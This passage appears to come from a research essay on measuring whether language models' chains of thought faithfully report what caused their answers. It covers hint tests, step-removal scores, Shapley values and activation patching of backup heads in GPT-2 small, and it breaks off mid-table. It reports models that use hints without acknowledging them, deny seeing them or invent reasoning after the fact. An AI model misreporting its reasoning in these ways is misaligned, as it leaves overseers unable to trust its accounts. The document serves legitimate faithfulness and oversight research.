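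A 2026 revision of the paper tested eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. It calls a step *decorative* if the step hardly affects the answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. High scores were rare. For a 7-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

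Zhao and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from each chain, which largely preserved accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a series of single removals, because the low-scoring steps could not stand in for one another when all of them were gone. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on its own shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its reasoning went from 732 tokens to 488, or about a third shorter. (Zhao and colleagues give the reduction as 66%, but 488 is about 67% *of* 732.)

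They also found evidence in the model's activations for using both differences. They computed the average change in activations from low-scoring to high-scoring steps, then added or subtracted it at other steps to make the model follow or ignore them. This intervention changed the model's answer in 10.0% of cases in one test and 41.6% in another when they selected the high-scoring steps using only the first difference, compared with 38.0% and 62.5% when they used the full score. Steps that matter only when others fail apparently have something in common, in the model's activations, with steps that the answer plainly needs.

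### Three cases with the same score

The True-Thinking Score still has trouble with the most basic cases. Suppose a chain has two steps, the model gives the original answer with probability 1 or 0, and we want to score step 2. Consider three ways in which the chain might work:

- *Both steps needed.* Step 1 adds the tens of 36 and 59, step 2 adds the units, and the model needs both results to reach 95.
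- *Either enough.* Each step contains the total, and the model uses both.
- *Idle backup.* Each step contains the total, but the model takes it from step 1 and would turn to step 2 only if step 1 were wrong.

If both steps are needed, altering step 2 while step 1 is intact lowers the probability of the answer from 1 to 0, so the first difference is 1. If step 1 is already wrong, an intact step 2 can't produce the answer, so the second difference is 0. In the other two cases, altering step 2 changes nothing while step 1 is intact, but an intact step 2 can still produce the answer if step 1 is wrong.

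| How the chain works | Intact context | Altered context | True-Thinking Score of step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps needed | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Either enough | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Idle backup | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |

The score is 0.5 in all three cases, although step 2 was indispensable in the first, one of two contributors in the second and irrelevant in the third. Reporting the two differences separately would distinguish the first case from the others, but not the second from the third, for which both differences are identical.

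Step 1 causes a different problem because the model must answer before it sees step 2. If both steps are needed, the answer is wrong whether or not step 1 is intact, so step 1 scores 0 and looks purely decorative. In the other two cases it scores 1. This may be part of the reason Zhao and colleagues find that later steps tend to score higher. They describe their method as an approximate probe that may miss some causal paths.

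A low score is also ambiguous if the network can do the sum internally. On the standby run, the internal sum would supply 95 whenever the steps failed, so all four probabilities would be 1. Both steps would then score 0, even though the answer came from them.

### Why more removals don't help

It may seem that a cleverer formula could separate the last two cases, but no formula can if it uses only which sets of intact steps lead to the answer. Let S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the corresponding step is intact and A be 1 if the answer is 95. If the model uses both steps, the equation is:

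A = S₁ or S₂

For the idle backup, let R₁ and R₂ be 1 if the model actually takes the total from step 1 or step 2:

R₁ = S₁
R₂ = S₂ and not R₁
A = R₁ or R₂

These equations have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy. An experimenter who only edits steps and reads answers can't observe R₁ and R₂. Without them, the equation for A reduces to S₁ or S₂, as the rock-throwing story did when Lee and Bareinboim left out the rocks. It would reduce to the same equation if step 2 supplied the total and step 1 were the unused backup.

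| Steps left intact | Answer | Source if the model uses both | Source if step 2 is a backup | Source if step 1 is a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95 | both steps | step 1 | step 2 |
| Step 1 only | 95 | step 1 | step 1 | step 1 |
| Step 2 only | 95 | step 2 | step 2 | step 2 |
| Neither | not 95 | none | none | none |

The three possibilities differ only in the first row, the original run, where the answer is 95 in all of them. Any score computed from the answer column is therefore the same for all three. Yet the definitions that count Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's, such as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, give three different results once R₁ and R₂ are in the model. In a longer chain of *n* steps, testing all 2ⁿ combinations of steps wouldn't always show which steps produced the answer either, because two models of the run can give the same answer for every combination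 and still differ in which steps produced it.

Removing steps and checking whether the answer changes therefore can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, no matter how many steps we remove or how we combine the results.

The argument does not apply to every experiment. One experiment could measure the model's confidence. If 95 is noticeably more probable with both steps than with step 1 alone, then step 2 made a difference. If the probabilities are equal, the question stays open. Another experiment could give the steps different totals, such as 85 in step 1 and 75 in step 2, and see which one the model repeats, though this identifies the source only in the edited run. Kang and colleagues' experiments, which froze attention, are more promising because they intervene on how the model uses the text, not just on the text.

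### Sharing credit between steps

Several measures assign partial credit, which seems appropriate when no single step was decisive. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. An event that isn't a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters has responsibility 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before one supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6.

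Degrees of responsibility usefully give redundant reasoning steps less credit than indispensable ones, but still some. If two steps are both needed, each has responsibility 1. If either is enough, we have to remove one before the other matters, so each has responsibility 1/2. With ten steps, any one of which is enough, each has responsibility 1/10.

The measure still can't identify an idle backup from the text alone. In a model that contains only the throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy each have responsibility 1/2, and Chockler and Halpern note that such a model does not distinguish rocks that hit simultaneously from Suzy's rock hitting first. Once the model also includes a variable for whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's responsibility is 1 and Billy's is 0. (If we exclude situations in which Billy's accurate throw misses, Suzy's is 1/2, but Billy's is still 0.) The formula works when the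 model has the right variables. For a chain of thought, these would be R₁ and R₂, which nobody can determine from the text.

Chockler and Halpern have a second measure for people who don't know which causal model is correct. They imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner, only one of whom has a live bullet. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0. But if each is equally likely to have had it, each has a *degree of blame* of 1/10, which is the expected value of his responsibility. We can apply this to the sum. If we think it equally likely that the language model used both steps, only step 1 or only step 2, then step 2's responsibility is 1/2, 0 or 1 respectively, and its expected value is 1/2. So a score of 1/2 may mean that step 2 was one of two contributors, or only that we don't know what it did.

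*Shapley values* divide credit differently. They come from game theory, where they are used to share out the winnings of a team. We imagine adding the steps one at a time in every possible order, note how much each step changes the result when it joins, and average over the orders. With two steps, step 2's share is the average of what it adds when step 1 is already there and what it adds when step 1 is missing:

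½ × [A(both) − A(step 1 only)] + ½ × [A(step 2 only) − A(neither)]

This is the True-Thinking Score of a second step, provided that an intact step never makes the answer less probable. Like that score, it is 1/2 in all three cases. The problem remains in longer chains. In a chain of *n* steps, each step gets 1/*n* whether all of them are needed or any one of them is enough.

Leo Gao (2023), in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, applied Shapley values to the numbers in chains written by OpenAI's models. Gao had first changed a random number in GPT-4's solutions to school word problems and let the model rewrite everything after it. In 68% of the cases where the original answer was right, the error didn't carry through to the new answer, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. Of the problems that GPT-4 got wrong when it had to answer without a chain, it still solved 65% after the change.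 An answer ready in advance can't explain those cases, so the model must have recovered by using the rest of the text, the question or its new reasoning.

Gao argues for Shapley values because a model may use several copies of a number and in effect take a vote among them. Changing one copy then has little effect, although the model is using all of them. Shapley values would give each of three copies a third of the credit. In one example chain, the credit was spread more widely for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and more widely for GPT-3.5 than for an older model. If that holds generally, removing steps one at a time will make more capable models look less faithful, even if they rely on their text just as much. This could explain part of the trend Lanham and colleagues found with larger models, but the evidence is a single example from models that are now several generations old.

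Shapley values depend only on which combinations of steps lead to the answer, so they can't show whether the model took a vote among the steps or used one and kept the others as backups. This limitation is more serious than one commenter's objection that Shapley values allow the steps to join in any order, whereas order matters in text. The orders are only a way of averaging over combinations, and an experimenter can keep the remaining steps in their original places.

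Wei and colleagues use a simpler approximation in AttriCoT, the method that estimates a step's importance by removing it. They assume that the log probability of each later piece of text is a sum of separate contributions from the earlier pieces, and they estimate these contributions by fitting the sum to the results of the removals. A sum cannot represent two steps that are each enough on their own. Removing only one of two such steps changes nothing, so the best fit gives both a contribution of 0. If we add the result of removing both, the best fit gives each a contribution of 1/2, which is also what it gives when both steps are needed.

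For the idealised cases, the measures give step 2 these scores:

| Measure | Both steps needed | Either enough | Step 2 an idle backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one step at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True-Thinking Score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility, from the text alone | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Linear model, single removals | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear model, all combinations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

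The last two columns match in every row, as the argument requires. Of these measures, only the degree of responsibility gives redundant steps some credit while still distinguishing them from steps necessary for the answer.

Wei and colleagues also tried a version of AttriCoT that removes some pairs of steps. They judged each version by removing the pieces of text that it ranked highest and measuring how much less probable the later text became. Removing pairs improved the results only slightly, for example from 231.0 to 232.4 for one model on GSM8K. Redundant pairs may be rare, but the test would have missed most of them because it draws only as many random pairs as there are pieces of text. With 50 pieces there are 1,225 possible pairs, so any particular redundant pair has about a 4% chance of being tested. Wei and colleagues list the linear equations and the reliance on single removals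 as limitations.

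## Hint tests and causes the explanation leaves out

Editing or removing steps can show whether the text mattered, but not whether it leaves out another cause. To test for omissions, researchers usually plant a cause themselves, in the form of a hint.

### How a hint test works

The usual design has four stages:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
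3. Keep the runs in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains in those runs acknowledge the hint.

The design comes from Turpin and colleagues' (2023) *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for a new question. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering.

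In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve open models, using 498 questions. The five kinds that add text to the prompt moved the answer to the hinted option in about a third of the runs tested. These are the 10,276 cases that Young also used to compare scoring methods. By the strictest method, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

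| Content of the hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata gives this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

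DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests the score was higher because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model was perhaps a later version. The score also depends on which text counts as the explanation. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final responses, the part users normally read. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

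### Runs that the test discards

A hint test that keeps only the runs where the hint changed the answer applies the but-for test to the hint. It discards any run in which the model would have given the hinted answer anyway, even if the hint helped to produce it. Suppose the prompt includes a note that 36 + 59 is 95. The model may do the sum, read the note and use both, in which case the note is one of two sufficient causes. Or it may copy the note without doing the sum, though it could easily have done so, in which case the note preempts the model's own calculation. The hint test discards both runs, because the answer is 95 with or without the note.

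Young's hints always named a wrong option, which limits how many runs the test discards. Without hints, the models answered between 67.7% and 90.9% of the questions correctly. Young chose the hinted option at random from the three wrong ones, so a model's original answer should have matched the hint on only about 3% to 11% of questions. If the hints had named the right option, the test would have discarded most of the runs. That case matters in practice because a leaked answer key is usually correct.

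Some evidence suggests that hints affect the runs that the test discards. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) compares runs with and without a hint on 40 problems that the model solved both times. With the hint, the model typically committed to its answer much earlier. The hint clearly affected how the run went, though this doesn't prove that the model took its answer from the hint.

A developer can also raise the score by changing which runs count. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a program that removes a hint if the model's explanation doesn't credit it. The model then gives its unhinted answer, so the run no longer counts as a changed answer. The paper proves that, if the model is deterministic and the program always recognises a credited hint, the score is exactly 1. Users benefit because an uncredited hint no longer affects the answer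 they get, but the model is no more likely than before to credit the hints it uses.

### Answers that change by chance

A model that samples its tokens at random may answer differently the second time even if it ignores the hint. In one experiment, Macar and colleagues asked each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. They counted the hint as effective if it raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. A hint that raised the share from 20% to 31% would count as effective, but almost two-thirds of the runs with the hint that gave the hinted answer might have done so anyway.

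Young reduced this problem by making the models choose the most probable token each time. Even so, any addition to a prompt can change the course of a long chain of thought, whatever the addition means. Adding a neutral sentence about as long as the hint would be a useful control. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful reasoning, instead uses open-ended questions that the model normally answers correctly, so a random change is unlikely to produce the exact wrong answer in the hint.

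Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer. They measured chance directly by recording how often each model chose the hinted option with no hint, then subtracted that rate from the share of runs in which the model followed the hint without acknowledging it. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the open models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

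Dhoot and colleagues also tried hints that a model could follow only by doing a calculation, such as converting letters to numbers and adding them. For most models, the rate of unacknowledged use was close to chance. The models may have had to write the calculation down, which would make this kind of cause hard to hide. But the researchers can't rule out that the models were less willing to follow a hint that took some work.

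### A hundred runs

The reported rate can be far from the truth, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 100 runs, and we know what happened in each. A chain *mentions* the hint if it refers to the hint at all, and *credits* the hint if it gives the hint as a reason for the answer.

| What happened | Runs | Unhinted answer different? | Hint a cause? | Mention the hint | Credit the hint |
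|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hint led to the answer | 40 | yes | yes | 24 | 16 |
| The hint and the model's own reasoning both acted, and each was enough | 30 | no | yes | 6 | 2 |
| The model ignored the hint, but its unhinted answer differed by chance | 10 | yes | no | 8 | 0 |
| The model ignored the hint and gave the same answer without it | 20 | no | no | 10 | 0 |

The test keeps the 50 runs in which the model gave a different answer without the hint. The explanation mentions the hint in 32 of these, so the reported rate is 64%. But the hint was a cause in 70 runs, and the explanation describes it as a cause in only 18 of them, or 26%.

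A judge that counted only credited hints would give a rate of 16 out of 50, or 32%. This is much closer to the share of actual causes the model disclosed, though partly by luck. If the model had credited the hint in 27 of the 30 runs with two sufficient causes, it would have disclosed 61% of the actual causes, but the test result would still be 32%.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, point out another weakness of counting mentions only where the answer changed. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole prompt in every explanation. They inserted random words into questions for 62 models and calculated the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. By this measure, larger models were more faithful.

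In the table, the chains mention the hint in 64% of the runs where the answer changed and in 32% of the others, which gives a correlation of 0.32. This measure doesn't reward indiscriminate mentions, but it treats every unchanged answer as one that the hint didn't affect. If more of the chains correctly mentioned the hint in the 30 runs with two sufficient causes, the score would fall.

### Mentioning a hint and crediting it

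It isn't always clear whether a chain credits a hint, so Young's overall rate ranged from 69.7% to 82.6% depending on the scoring method. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the twelve by the most lenient method and seventh by the strictest. These two methods disagreed most about the professor hint. The lenient one accepted 883 of the 2,034 chains that the strict one rejected, and rejected only two that the strict one accepted.

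Young illustrates the disagreement with a chain of thought in which the model notes the professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry and says it "also" arrives at B. The lenient method accepts this because the chain mentions the professor, while the strict judge rejects it because the chain presents the analysis as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible, but the model had chosen a different option without the professor's suggestion. Unless that was chance, its analysis was not independent of the hint. The chain mentions the hint but misdescribes its role, so the stricter verdict seems right if the aim is to report causes.

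The strict judge can also be too lenient. In another of Young's examples, it treats the words "expected format" as an implicit reference to an answer key. Language-model judges make plain errors too. Zaman and Srivastava tested their judge on 100 hand-labelled chains. It agreed with their labels 80% of the time, but only because most chains didn't credit the hint. Of the chains it marked as crediting the hint, 36% did, and it found only 31% of all the chains that credited the hint.

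Models often mention a hint in their reasoning without crediting it for their answer. Dhoot and colleagues tested successive training stages of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. Among runs that followed a hint in the question's metadata without crediting it, 48% of the chains of thought named the metadata after the first stage of training on example answers, and 76% did in the final version. A keyword search would have counted all of these mentions as disclosures.

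Even a chain that credits the hint may not explain how the hint changed the answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that switched to wrong answers when an expert endorsed them. In a selected set of runs, 73% of the chains referred to the expert. The researchers then ran seven tests that patched activations from unhinted runs into hinted ones, but they couldn't find a compact part of the network that carried the hint's influence, so their comparison of the chains with the model's internal process was inconclusive. They conclude that the mentions show only that the model acknowledged the hint.

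### Hints that act through the steps

A hint can also change the answer by influencing what the model writes, even if the model never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues collected 40 chains of thought in which a model gave the answer a professor had suggested and never mentioned the professor. They copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt with the question but no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

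In "nudged reasoning", the hint has a slight effect at many points on which fact the model recalls or whether it reconsiders. For example, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. In causal terms, the hint caused the answer by causing the steps. When the experiment removes the hint but keeps the written steps unchanged, the steps still lead towards the hinted answer.

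Zaman and Srivastava measured both routes. Let p(question, chain) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a version of the question and a chain of thought. They compared:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(plain question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted chain) − p(plain question, original chain)

The "original chain" is the one the model wrote without a hint. The direct effect is what the hint does when the chain stays the same, and the indirect effect is what the altered chain does when the hint is removed. The analysis included only chains that didn't acknowledge the hint. When the hint came from a professor, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was an answer in the metadata, which the model can copy, while the indirect effect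 was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option.

These effects are averages, so they don't show which route a particular run took. Part of the indirect effect may also come from the model copying the answer, since a hinted chain that states its answer will make that answer more likely in any prompt. Macar and colleagues' results are harder to explain by copying, because the hinted answer became more common well before the chains ended.

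### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues treat silence about a hint as unfaithfulness. They require an explanation to disclose "all the relevant causal aspects" of a conclusion, though they don't expect it to match the internal computation one to one. In one of their examples, the prompt for the triangle question includes the false statement that the sides add up to 32 cm. The model copies 32 into its last step without saying where it came from. Barez and colleagues suspect that such omissions are hard to avoid, because a network does many things in parallel and a single line of reasoning can describe only some of them.

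Zaman and Srivastava, replying to Barez and colleagues, argue that many chains of thought that don't mention the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any account of a distributed computation has to leave things out. To test this, they sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains would acknowledge the hint. For hints from a professor, this probability reached nearly 90% with 16 chains in one small model. For hints in the metadata or marked with black squares, extra chains made little difference in most of the smaller models.

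They argue that the rise for the professor hint is consistent with incomplete reporting but not with a model that is only occasionally faithful. But an occasionally faithful model would also produce a rise. If a model acknowledged the hint in a random 13% of its chains, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Whatever the reason for the omissions, this chance can never fall as the number of chains grows. And an acknowledgement in one run doesn't help the reader of another run learn what caused its answer.

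The mediation analysis is better evidence. If a hint acts through the steps, then the steps are real causes of the answer rather than a rationalization produced afterwards. Barez and colleagues could accept this, since they write that a chain can influence the answer and still omit other causes, in which case it offers partial transparency.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) judges faithfulness by how the prompt influences the answer. In its typical case of unfaithfulness, a hint changes the answer directly while the chain stays almost the same. A faithful chain must carry the information that determines the answer, help to cause the answer, and leave no such direct influence outside the chain. This criterion makes sense of much of the dispute, but Zaman and Srivastava often found direct effects about as large as the indirect effects through the chain, so many of their chains would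 still fail it.

It is fair to call a chain of thought incomplete if its steps carried the hint's influence, but that doesn't do much to defend it. Explanations may leave out minor causes, but a hint test keeps only runs in which the answer changed when the hint was added, so unless the change was due to chance, the hint made the difference. If someone asks why the model chose B when it would otherwise have chosen A, the hint is the main thing they need to know, and an explanation that omits it doesn't answer their question. How much detail to give about the hint is a separate question.

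### Omissions and false reports

An explanation can be false as well as incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, for example, described the schoolbook method, which the model hadn't used. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that denied seeing hints in the question that had affected their answers. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem included the hint that the answer was 4. The model invented arithmetic that ended in 4, and an analysis of the network found that these steps had little effect on the answer.

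A hint test gives the same score to a chain of thought that falsely reports the model's reasons and one that only omits the hint. But a reader who learns about an omitted hint can add it to an otherwise accurate account, while a reader of a false report has to discard part of what the model wrote. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test whether the stated steps affected the answer, as well as check whether the chain mentions the hint. If the hint influenced the answer through those steps, the chain left out a cause. If the steps had no effect and the model presented them as its reasons, the chain is a false report of the model's reasoning, even if every sentence about the subject is true.

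## Backup components and redundant circuits

Editing a chain of thought can't show which of two sufficient steps the model used, because the variables that record this are inside the network. Circuit researchers can intervene on such variables directly. They can switch off a single component, give it its value from another run, or hold it at its value from the current run. These interventions can distinguish an active cause from an idle backup, but the usual way of searching for circuits doesn't.

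### Two directions of patching

The simplest way to find the components that matter is *ablation*, removing a component's contribution and checking whether the model's output changes. The removed contribution has to be replaced with some value. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), some researchers use zero, some use the component's average over many prompts, and others use its value from a different prompt. An automated search starts at the output, tests each connection into it, keeps those that make a difference, and repeats the test one stage further back.

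*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two directions of patching. A model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". *Noising* copies a component's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run to see whether "Rome" disappears, which tests whether the component was necessary for that answer. *Denoising* copies the activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run to see whether "Rome" appears, which tests whether the component's value from the Colosseum run was sufficient to restore the answer.

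Noising is the but-for test applied to a component. Denoising is closer to the NESS test, because it tests whether a value the component actually had is enough to produce the answer when other conditions are missing.

Suppose two components feed a third. If the third requires input from both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either is enough, noising only one changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. So a search that uses only noising or only denoising can miss causes.

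Denoising can also miss earlier components that the answer depends on, because a component late in the network already reflects everything that came before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head passes "Nobel" along, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", although the answer also depended on the head.

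### Does ablation find the active component?

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on network internals has inherited the problems of the but-for test along with its benefits. One problem is that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A, which matters most for attribution graphs. The other is redundancy. If two neurons each raise a third nearly to its maximum, removing one of them has little effect, so a search that tests components one at a time may miss both.

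Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Preemption was already known, and Mueller considers it easier to handle. In the story of Suzy and Billy, ablation would find Suzy's throw, then Billy's once we removed hers.

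The claim about Billy is right, but the claim about Suzy doesn't follow. If Billy's rock shatters the bottle whenever Suzy doesn't throw, removing her throw doesn't change the outcome, which is why the but-for test fails in this example. Ablation finds the preempting component only when the backup doesn't fully compensate for its loss. If the backup compensates fully, ablating components one at a time finds neither the preempting component nor the backup.

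### Name completion in GPT-2 small

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences that contain two names. In one example, Mary and John went to a store and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". A model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. The correct name's logit was higher than the other name's by an average of 3.56.

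*Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of their names. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and three *name movers* copy the other name to the output. The researchers expected the circuit to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the model's margin in favor of the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name instead. The researchers labelled eight of these *backup name movers*. They suspect that the backups developed because parts of the network were randomly switched off during training, which favored a network that could work without them.

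Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three heads using different prompts, and set their outputs to zero instead of to an average. The margin fell by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also measured how much each group of heads added directly to the margin:

| Heads | Normal contribution | Contribution without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
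| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The name movers had supplied nearly the whole margin in favor of the right name, yet removing them reduced the margin by only about a ninth of what they had supplied. The documented backups replaced about 1.1 of the loss and the other 133 heads replaced slightly more, so the backups account for only about half of the recovery. Some of the other heads normally reduce the margin, and they may simply have reduced it less.

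Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about backups because backups compensate only partly for a removed component. They cite an earlier study in which backups made up about 70% of the lost contribution, leaving 30% to reveal the original component. In GPT-2 small, only 11% was left uncompensated even when three heads were removed together, so a search that ignores small effects could easily miss those heads.

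Denoising gives nearly the opposite result. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, restored the normal outputs of three name movers in runs on altered prompts, and this recovered 96.4% of the normal behaviour. The name movers therefore look almost sufficient for the behaviour, even though removing them has little effect. We would expect this if the name movers normally produce the behaviour and other components can take over when they are removed.

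In principle, the two directions together can also separate a backup from a second active cause. Suppose two components can each write the right name, or that the answer needs both:

| How the components work | Noising component 1 | Denoising component 1 | Denoising component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | answer lost | not restored | not restored |
| Either enough, both active | answer kept | restored | restored |
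| Component 2 an idle backup | answer kept | restored | not restored |

Unlike removing steps from a text, denoising can tell the last two cases apart. It restores the output that a component had on the original run, and an idle backup had none. In the earlier example of two written steps, the equivalent would be setting R₂, which represents whether the model took the total from step 2, to its actual value of 0.

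### Holding the backups still

If we remove only the name movers, the backups are free to respond. We need to prevent that response to find out what the name movers did on the original run. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7.

This is the modified Halpern-Pearl test, with the frozen heads as the witness set:

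1. On the original run, the name movers were active and the model preferred Mary. AC1 holds.
2. Removing the name movers alone leaves the preference for Mary in place, so the but-for test fails.
3. Removing them while holding the backups at their actual outputs tests whether Mary would still have won if the backups had gone on doing only what they were already doing. If not, AC2 holds.

The fit is closer here than in Kang and colleagues' experiment on written sums, because the witnesses keep the values they had before the removal, whereas Kang and colleagues froze attention patterns taken from other sums.

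In an idealised network with one primary route and one backup, "Mary" would no longer be the answer at the third stage. In GPT-2 small, "Mary" still leads by a margin of 1.7, so this witness set would not change the answer on a typical prompt. But the definition allows any witness set, and the eight documented backups had done only about half of the repair. Gong and colleagues also froze other groups of eight heads. Freezing the eight whose activity most closely followed that of the name movers lowered the margin by 1.97, to about 0.3, which is close enough to a tie that the answer would probably change on many prompts.

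Gong and colleagues caution that a large drop alone doesn't identify the backup branch. The effect of removing these eight heads along with the name movers was a poor match for the effect of removing the documented backups along with them. Which heads are in the group doesn't matter for actual causation, because witnesses only need to keep their actual values. A more serious concern is that freezing can itself do damage. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with wide variation, so some of the 0.57 may be unrelated to backups. The figures are averages over prompts, so they don't show on which runs the test succeeds. AC3 would also require checking whether removing only one or two of the name movers was enough.

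These witnesses would not qualify under productive actual causation, and neither would the frozen attention patterns. The name movers could still qualify as a cause of the margin's exact size, because that size depends on them in the ordinary but-for sense.

### Searching for backups

Researchers can freeze a backup only after they have found it. The method that Gong and colleagues propose, *conditional co-ablation*, takes a set of primary components that is already known and gives every other component a score:

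score = effect of removing it once the primaries are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

The effect is the size of the change in the model's predictions over all possible next tokens. A simplified version of their proof shows why the first term is needed. Let P be 1 if the primary is present and B be 1 if the backup is present:

Output = P + (1 − P) × B

While P is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is, so removing the backup has no effect, just like removing a component that does nothing. Once P is 0, removing the backup changes the output from 1 to 0, but removing the useless component still has no effect. Scoring each component separately in the intact model can therefore give a perfectly dormant backup the same score as a useless component.

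Gong and colleagues tested the method on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup would rank above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, the first term of its score alone reached 0.758, and the best standard method for scoring heads in the intact model reached 0.665. The result also depended on which heads were removed, since removing other groups of three that did similar damage gave an average of about 0.40.

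Conditional co-ablation's advantage over measurements on the intact model is smaller than 0.665 suggests. Without removing anything, ranking heads by how similar their activity was to the name movers' reached 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attended to the right name reached 0.96, though the second measure requires knowing what name movers attend to. Both work because the real backups, unlike the one in the proof, are not completely dormant. Even so, similar activity is only a clue, while conditional co-ablation measures a change in a head's effect on the output.

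### What a small circuit leaves out

A circuit's faithfulness score measures how well it reproduces the model's output on its own. Wang and colleagues measured this as the gap between the full model's margin and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's margin, for their circuit, but only 0.1 for a simpler circuit without the backups. In Asiaee's tests, increasing the number of restored heads from 3 to 13 raised recovery only from 96.4% to 97.2%. Scores like these are therefore a poor test of whether a circuit is missing components.

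Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain this with three kinds of *gate*, or ways in which several connections can jointly affect a component:

| Gate | How the connections combine | Noising finds | Denoising finds | The smallest circuit that reproduces the output keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all are needed | all of them | at most some | all of them |
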